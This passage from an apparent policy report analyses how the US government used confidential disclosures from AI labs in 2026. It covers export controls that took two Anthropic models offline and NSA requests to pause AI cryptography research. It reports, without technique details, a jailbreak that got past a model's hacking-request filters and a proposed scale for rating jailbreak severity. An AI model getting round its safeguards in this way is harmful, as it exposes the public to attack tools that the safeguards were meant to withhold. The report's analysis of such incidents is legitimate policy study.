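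These recipients have very different powers. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a lab that fails to report, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model's release. From August 2026 the European Commission could order a lab to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. A frank report can therefore give the Commission, but not California, grounds to control a model, although the Commission's order would apply only within the EU.

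### The Mythos briefings

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave access to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their own systems first.

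The announcement mentioned "ongoing discussions" with US officials. Anthropic told Platformer, for *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, that it had briefed senior officials before the launch on what the model could do in attack and defence. The officials included staff at CAISI and at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian cyber defence agency. An unnamed company official gave the same account to Bloomberg, in a story the Miami Herald ran as *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and neither includes the dates of the briefings or how much detail officials received.

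Officials first wanted to use the model themselves. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell urged bank chiefs to use it to look for weaknesses in their banks. A week later the White House budget office told Cabinet departments that it was preparing safeguards so that they could use a version. The NSA was already using Mythos by 21 April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although CISA, which Anthropic had briefed, still had no access. The Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

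The White House then told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos (for a total of roughly 120), The Next Web reported in *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government. Anthropic announced wider access in June in *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

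No reported order or licence requirement backed the April objection. It went to a company that had other dealings with the government, as did the NSA's request to Xerox about Merkle's ciphers. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's designation in court while White House officials discussed ways around the designation.

### What changed White House policy

Trump began by revoking Biden's order, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building". By early May 2026 the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to get first access to models without the power to block their release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, went further and compared the process to drug approval, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett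 Says* (2026). On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an order hours before the ceremony. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) quotes his worry about getting "in the way of that lead" over China. He signed an order in June.

There is reasonable evidence that Mythos hastened this change, but much less that the private briefings did. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, Anthropic's announcement sped up "existing efforts". A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a plan for the Pentagon to test models used by federal, state and local governments was in the works before the Mythos release. By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos at finding flaws, so officials would soon have faced the same problem even if Anthropic had told them nothing.

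The main evidence for the briefings concerns Vance. A *Wall Street Journal* article, reposted by SarkariForms as *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, reports that a White House briefing helped to alarm him before an April call with the heads of the leading AI companies, and that this call set off the administration's response. The article doesn't identify who gave the briefing. It may have been Anthropic, officials passing on what Anthropic had told them, or intelligence staff with their own assessment.

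The date of the call is uncertain too. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) relays a CNBC report of a call a week before the launch. If this was the same call, Vance was alarmed before the public announcement, which makes a private source more likely. But he could also have learned of the model's dangers from the news, because Anthropic had accidentally leaked a draft post about them about two weeks before the launch. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places the call in the same week as a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside vendor, which would put the call after the launch. The lists of participants also differ, so there may have been two calls.

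The unauthorised access could also help explain why the White House cited security when it opposed adding users. Still, that objection is the most likely case of a private disclosure leading to an attempt at control. Officials probably learned of the plan to add 70 organisations from Anthropic, which hadn't announced it publicly and said it was discussing additional users with the government.

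## Export controls on Anthropic's models and pre-release review, June to November 2026

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected users access to Mythos, according to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. The same day, President Trump signed the executive order on advanced AI that he had postponed in May. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's two newest models offline, which the order had not directed it to do.

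The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design a review system for advanced models. They were to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to test such a model before giving it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The White House text also calls for officials to protect the developer's intellectual property during testing.

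The draft that Trump rejected in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the scheme as voluntary in form but notes that it was the administration's first direct involvement in testing such models before release.

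### Release, recall and return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with automated filters that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic had worked with American and British officials to test these safeguards, and a person close to the company told Freifeld of Reuters that the US government had approved the release.

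Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable 5. Its researchers found a jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards) and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged Jassy to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models were a worry.

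At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June the government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models were still up at 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story published by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everybody.

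The rule on its face restricted only foreigners, but it worked as a recall of the models, as the government intended. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter would take the models offline, and Lutnick told him that was the goal.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington for talks that lasted more than two weeks. According to the same official, CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate and made it go further. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted partners and for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*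 (2026). Fable 5 remained under control. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the terms again, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. On 30 June, after 18 days, he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help test it. It also promised to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to show them its reports on hostile users before publication.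 It offered research teams and significant computing power for the government's priorities, and help with a voluntary industry standard.

Some of this continued testing that the company had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much it conceded. The promise to report jailbreaks is the most striking, because officials had just imposed the controls in response to news of a jailbreak.

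Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If officials and companies had shared such a scale in June, they might at least have been able to identify where they disagreed.

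### How serious was the jailbreak?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Trump adviser David Sacks's claim that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, five other companies also found a workaround that opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

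In Anthropic's tests using Amazon's technique, however, Fable 5 identified a number of software flaws and in one case produced code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. One of them, Katie Moussouris, had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic shared with her. In Axios' *Anthropic's Fable 5 scramble* (2026), she calls the government's response "way out of line" with the report.

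Officials described their own tests only in general terms, so outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's results. These are fairly persuasive, since Amazon and the government had the same report and could have contradicted them. Still, a safeguard that fails on a harmless task may also fail on a dangerous one, and officials who heard of the problem on Thursday had little time to find out whether this one would. Anthropic replies that it deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests, so that a minor jailbreak would unlock only harmless ones. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

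The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. According to Sacks, in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, citing Politico, describes about 24 hours of persuasion by senior officials. People close to Anthropic say that the government gave no warning before Friday and no details when it called, and that the company never refused to fix anything. If the talks did last 24 hours, they must have started almost as soon as Jassy had spoken to Bessent, and officials may have spent the early part talking to each other. In both accounts, the government asked for a voluntary withdrawal before it used its legal powers.

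Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order. This is odd because the order was voluntary, the agencies had until August to design the framework, and Anthropic had already let officials test the model. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned the company to treat this release as the order's first test, so officials apparently expected more than the order specified.

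### The legal theory

Lutnick's letter was private, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June. To stop Anthropic from serving foreign users, the Commerce Department needed legal authority, an item that the export rules cover, and an act that counts as exporting it.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick cited as authority. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

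Lawyers at Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis. But section 744.22 concerns particular countries, while the letter applied equally to a Canadian working in Ohio and an intelligence officer in Beijing. The government's best answer is probably that Anthropic already barred users in China, so an order limited to China would have changed little on paper, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably pose as somebody from a friendlier country.

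Two Democrats and two Republicans also raised a procedural problem. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He may well be right that is-informed letters in general don't need such review, but that doesn't obviously answer the question about section 4817.

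The rules cover "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. A model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, fit this definition best, because anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. However, Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves, and he didn't identify any controlled product that they would help someone make or use. The Biden administration had written a rule to control weights directly, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

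The order's legal basis is weakest on whether anything was exported. Fable 5's weights stayed on servers while users sent questions and received answers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crossed the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The deemed-export rule applies only when a company releases technology or source code, so the order's effect on ordinary users depends on whether letting someone use a model remotely counts as releasing it.

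Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such access probably isn't an export. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of software as outside the export rules if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power.

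The government could reply that a model's answers do reveal something. Someone who asks enough questions can train another model on the replies, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the form that computers run, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a conversation with a model a release.

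Another argument, which Rozenshtein discusses, seems more promising for the government. An answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack tool covered by the rules. The export would then be the answer, and the user would clearly have received it. This argument would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning a French student from asking Fable 5 about grammar only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers. The legal question would therefore depend on the same disputed facts about the jailbreak.

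The controls had a firmer basis when applied to any foreign employees who handled the weights, because those employees could receive the technology itself. Rozenshtein notes that applying the controls to them might also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic had a possible defence in an exemption for widely distributed software. But its stronger argument was that users never receive the model, which makes it hard to maintain that the company has published it. The free-speech objections from the encryption cases might also apply. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein had called the authority plausible, but was writing the day before the letter became public.

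The department could have avoided some of this trouble by publishing a rule that covered every model above a certain level of ability. Mayer Brown points out that the control list has a holding category that could be used for such a rule. Emergency sanctions law, the other obvious option, seems weaker for the government. It covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials".

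No court has ruled on these measures. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued on 23 June, claiming that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As with *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, the restriction ended before the courts had settled whether it was lawful.

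### Why the government acted

Amazon's private report best explains the timing. Officials had known about Mythos since April and, by Anthropic's account, had cleared Fable 5, yet they acted the day after Jassy's call. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. The call could still have started the process, since the official who spoke to Axios said the government ran its tests once it became clear that there was an issue to address.

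Some officials wanted export controls before Amazon found anything. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, many of them abroad. The company later told them that it had added about 50 more. Anthropic took several days to supply the new names, and officials began to consider export controls, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*. One name was a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China. (SK Telecom, identified in other reports as the company, denied any such link, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when asked.) By the time Fable 5 came out, the NSA was pressing for emergency controls.

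Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their discussions of the jailbreak. Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence fits this suspicion better than Amazon's discovery, but the department had to allege such a risk to use section 744.22, so the reference may not reflect its real reasons.

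The customer list is the best evidence in the Anthropic case that a confidential disclosure to the government led to control. The list did not describe the model's capabilities, which officials already knew. They seem to have objected to who was getting the model and to how late they heard about it, so fuller and earlier disclosure might have helped Anthropic.

The April briefings probably mattered less, since for two months afterwards the government imposed no export controls on Mythos and the NSA used it. But Anthropic had also told officials and the public that the model was too dangerous for general release, which made it hard to persuade them later that a flaw in the public version's safeguards was minor.

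Anthropic's public release of Fable 5 made the matter more serious because it put the model within reach of hundreds of millions of people, but the department's legal power did not depend on the release. Under the department's broad view of exports, Anthropic was already exporting Mythos when it gave foreign organisations access, so Lutnick could have sent a similar letter weeks earlier.

The role of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to assess. Sacks denied that it influenced the decision. Yet Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Months of hostility may have made officials quicker to conclude that Anthropic was not taking them seriously. But they lifted the controls after 18 days, while the Pentagon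 dispute was still in court, which would be odd if they had mainly wanted to punish the company.

An official gave Axios another reason on the day of the letter, saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. This can't have been the only reason, because a better filter on Fable 5 would not have made the government's computers more secure. But this concern may help explain why a narrow jailbreak led to a ban on both models.

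### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI showed the government what GPT-5.6 could do before launching it. At officials' request, the company first released the model to a small group of trusted partners, on 26 June, and gave the government their names. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes chief executive Sam Altman, who called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI described the limited launch as a short-term step and the surest way to a wider one. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

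OpenAI's case is more worrying than Anthropic's for a lab considering a confidential report, even though the restriction was much milder. OpenAI told officials about an unreleased model, and they asked it to hold the model back. The company had no public feud with the Pentagon, and Altman had sat beside Trump at a summit nine days earlier. But OpenAI had disclosed an imminent launch as well as a capability, and officials might have made the same request if they had read about the launch in the news. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic lose two models.

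In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask what was in it. The labs that negotiate with officials presumably know, but a smaller developer can't look up whether its model would qualify, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats competitors alike. By September the administration's relations with Anthropic had improved. When asked whether the administration trusted Amodei, Lutnick said yes and explained, "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

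### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system. It calls the controls on Anthropic a stark contradiction of the June order. Section 3(c) of the order provides that "[n]othing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models.

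The disclaimer only prevents officials from citing section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme. They can still create one under another law, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already had. Lutnick relied on export law, so the letter of 12 June didn't breach the disclaimer, though it must have surprised any lab that had read the disclaimer as ruling out licensing.

For 18 days, until 30 June, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before it could serve a foreign customer. The requirement covered only two models, both Anthropic's.

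The government has since got what it wanted by asking, but labs have reason to treat its requests as more than requests. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next lab come forward, he replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without an order. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, could have Mythos 5.

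So the think tank is roughly right about what happens in practice, though it misreads the text. A lab with a model as capable as these would take a serious risk by launching it against the government's wishes, but the launch would be lawful, as it would not be under a true licensing law. However, licensing laws usually include published standards, a deadline and a right of appeal. Even encryption exporters had some of these protections by the late 1990s, whereas a lab that agrees to a private request has no formal decision to challenge in court.

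Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic repeated that it wanted such a power to follow a fair process set by statute. It objected to how the government had acted, and a licensing law might have suited it better than the requests that followed.

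## Cryptographic weaknesses reported to the US government, December 2026

By the autumn of 2026, officials were making requests about the labs' research as well as their product launches. Most of the public evidence for this dates from the first week of December, when the government announced that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in cryptography now in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and had consulted the government about disclosing them.

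The two companies also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. NIST approved those standards to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the main public-key methods on today's web, because a large quantum computer could break both. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to switch their systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. The faster schedule is probably the best public sign of how seriously they take their findings. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a presidential order of June 2026 set deadlines of 2030 or 2031 even for high-value systems.

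### Two notices on 2 December

The NSA issued two notices that Wednesday. In one, it told the owners of national security systems, which hold the government's classified information, to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum methods. It called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". In the other, issued with CISA and the White House cyber office, the NSA said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. The agencies had consulted the companies on that assessment but did not name them or the algorithms in either notice.

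Both notices could be accurate. Foreign intelligence services are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. An attack that becomes practical in five years therefore endangers a military plan that must stay secret for twenty, but not a shopping order. Some equipment also checks its software updates with built-in cryptography that nobody can replace, so a device bought this year could stay vulnerable as long as it is in use. Still, readers had to work out most of this themselves, and a threat could be immediate without being widespread.

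Many people assumed the worst. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that bitcoin fell by more than 20 per cent. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official as saying, "People don't need to hoard food," and describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated attempt to calm things down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also issued a statement, reminding the companies that they had promised in the White House Accord to act responsibly.

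Part of the confusion arose because Anthropic had published a different result on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the American warning concerned something else. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes Whitehouse as saying that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms "currently in use", which he wouldn't name.

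### Which algorithms, and when

The technical guidance that the NSA published with its warning is the best clue to which algorithms are affected. The agency told operators to find and remove several methods, including some widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. It did not say that anyone had broken these methods, and none of them is currently approved for national security systems anyway. As a stopgap, it suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys.

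*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outsiders' interpretations of this. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's list that the labs may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken". Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. However, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the claim that nobody has broken RSA with 2,048-bit keys, the size in common use.

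P-256 is the best guess, but the evidence is thin. Schneier's source may have been repeating Valsorda's inference, in which case there is only one piece of evidence. Schneier also warned that cryptographers use "broken" in an unusual sense. They would call an algorithm broken if it should take 2^128 steps to defeat and somebody found a way to do it in 2^100, even though a machine performing 10^12 steps a second would still need about 40 billion years.

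Anthropic and OpenAI say only that they made the discoveries "in recent months" and are deliberately withholding the exact timing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs and the administration had been discussing the subject privately since the summer.

### Whether the government imposed secrecy

No secrecy order or classification decision covering the findings is public, and neither the companies nor the agencies have mentioned one. One could still exist, because such measures can be kept secret. However, a secrecy order requires a patent application, and there is no sign that either lab filed one.

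There are some hints of classification. Whitehouse said that Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, but the NSA may only have classified its own account of the discovery, as it can with anything it writes. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, but the penalty he mentions for talking is losing access to further information. That sounds more like a private promise than a legal duty, since anyone who leaks classified information risks prosecution.

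The evidence that officials made a request is much stronger. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a republished Reuters story, cites two people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research because the NSA asked them to. One of them said that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google's work had mostly stopped in November. VandeHei also reports the request but is unsure whether every lab complied. Faisal reports that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that who sees such research, and when, is a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make".

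In this case the NSA asked the companies to stop their work, whereas it had asked IBM and Xerox to keep quiet about work they had already done. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission's 1969 instruction to Keith Brueckner to stop his fusion research, though the Commission had statutory authority.

The NSA may go further. It has shown the companies proposed rules under which people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency would get the first look at significant findings. Customers would also find it harder to use commercial models to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The labs employ many foreign researchers, so a clearance rule would force them to seek exemptions or reserve the work for Americans. One source said that some foreign cryptographers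 might find their own work classified and be unable to read it. (Adi Shamir and his colleagues could at least go on reading their own paper.)

If these accounts are right, this is the clearest American case of a confidential report leading to control without another trigger. VandeHei reports that the labs told the NSA and CAISI they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption, and that the request to pause came in response. The models were unreleased, and nobody is known to have sought a patent or an export ruling. But the accounts rely on unnamed sources, and officials also test unreleased models, so they might have noticed the progress without being told.

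### The findings that Anthropic published

Officials have not tried to suppress everything the labs discover about cryptography. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new American digital signature standard. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, the company reported that its model had effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, although experts had been reviewing the scheme for two years. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so publishing the attack put no users at risk, and it spared future users a weak standard.

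The lattice result is a more informative comparison, because it concerned standards that governments were already telling people to adopt. Anthropic first showed it to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. The company still published it for others to check, several weeks after it had reportedly paused its research. The attack was theoretical and would need a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Anthropic said it had no practical consequences for today's systems, though it lowered the company's "long-term confidence in structured lattices".

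The withheld break seems to be closer to a usable attack than the published one, since Whitehouse called the two discoveries "not in the same ballpark". It is also harder to remedy. HAWK's designers could protect everybody within a day by withdrawing it, but nobody can remove elliptic curves from the world's browsers, phones and bank machines that quickly. Until they are replaced, a published method would help attackers more than defenders. Whether people use the algorithm can't alone explain why one break was published and the other withheld, because some people already use the lattice standards. Immediate danger can't explain it either, because the labs say that the withheld weaknesses aren't an immediate threat.

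That is an explanation of what Anthropic did, and the NSA may apply a different test. HAWK also came before the reported pause, so it is poor evidence of what the agency would now accept.

### The comparison with IBM

IBM's silence over differential cryptanalysis is the closest precedent for the withheld findings.

| | IBM, from 1974 | Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discoverers | IBM's cipher designers, though the NSA probably knew already | Researchers at each lab, using unreleased models; whether the NSA knew is secret |
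| Source of the silence | A request from the NSA | Consultation with the government, by the labs' account; unnamed sources add a request to stop research |
| Users safe from the attack | Users of DES | Users who have moved to post-quantum methods |
| Users still exposed | Users of other ciphers, such as NTT's FEAL | Everyone who relies on the unnamed algorithms, including the labs |
| Public warning | None for about sixteen years | A general warning within months |

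IBM had strengthened DES against the attack before selling it, so its silence endangered only other companies' customers. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, don't control the algorithms, and their own systems will stay exposed until they finish switching to replacements. They therefore have good reason to want a prompt warning, and they say they stressed to officials the need to move "responsibly and quickly".

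The NSA also seems to have had a different aim in 2026 than in the 1970s, when it wanted to preserve an American advantage over other countries. It publicly urged a change of algorithms, which will make any foreign ministry that takes the advice harder to spy on. An agency that mainly wanted to exploit the weaknesses would be unlikely to have done this. However, the NSA may have decided that the secret couldn't last, because two companies had separately made discoveries of this kind within a few months.

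Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. If it did, and kept quiet so that it could read other people's messages, the world is now rushing to replace algorithms it could have replaced gradually. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, but this is only weak evidence that the NSA didn't know, since a British official might not know what the NSA had found or might not be free to say. Wheatley quotes Soghoian's complaint that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The 2026 warning is some evidence that defense took priority, though the agency's treatment of IBM is a reason not to assume this.

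### What a warning tells rival states

In December 2026 anyone could read on the NSA's website that there were new discoveries about cryptography in use, whereas Georgy Flerov had to infer the American atomic project from missing journal articles. This information is valuable because the biggest risk in an expensive mathematical search is that there may be nothing to find. VandeHei reports that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A rival with a model nearly as good would mostly need the confidence to spend the money, and the American government has now supplied some of that confidence. The guidance also helped outsiders guess where to look, as Valsorda did within two days. The labs' refusal to date their discoveries makes more sense given what rivals could learn, since the dates would show how hard the search had been.

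Saying nothing would have kept these hints from rivals but left everyone else using weak algorithms. Silence might not have worked for long either, because by late November people online were already speculating that AI was close to breaking encryption. The NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, and VandeHei reports that they were pleased.

The pause in research is harder to justify. Anthropic and OpenAI cite Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who argued that week that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The labs' separate discoveries support her argument, as do estimates, relayed by one of Reuters' sources, that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. That source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, though only in cryptography.

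Officials could reply that they need only a delay. The export controls of the 1990s slowed the spread of strong encryption without stopping it, and an extra six months would be very useful while companies are replacing their algorithms. However, a pause at an American lab delays a Chinese lab only if the Chinese lab would have learned from the American work. Withholding the results already stops the Chinese lab from reading them, unless it steals them, which some intelligence officials fear, according to VandeHei. Research that nobody has done can't be stolen, so the pause offers some protection, at least until the labs' security is good enough to make it unnecessary.

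But pausing the research also deprives defenders of what they would have learned from it. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that limits on finding vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. The argument is strongest for the post-quantum standards, because officials are telling the whole country to move to them quickly and they are based on the same lattice mathematics in which Anthropic has just lost some confidence. NIST says it still trusts the standards. If NIST is wrong, the best time to find out is before everyone has switched, and the labs that reportedly paused their research have some of the best tools for checking.

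## Which US powers could reach a confidential AI capability report

The NSA reportedly asked the labs to pause their cryptography research, and they did. It is much less clear that any agency could have ordered them to. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021) ranked ten existing powers by how likely officials were to use them on AI for national security. Research funding, limits on foreign investment and export controls ranked highest. Secrecy orders came sixth, the Defense Production Act eighth, and automatic secrecy from the moment of creation, as with nuclear weapons information, last. The ranking held up well for export controls but less well for the Defense Production Act. The paper described applying that act to AI as hard to imagine, but President Biden did so in 2023. The paper deliberately excluded informal pressure, which officials used to get OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

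### A report with no patent and no release

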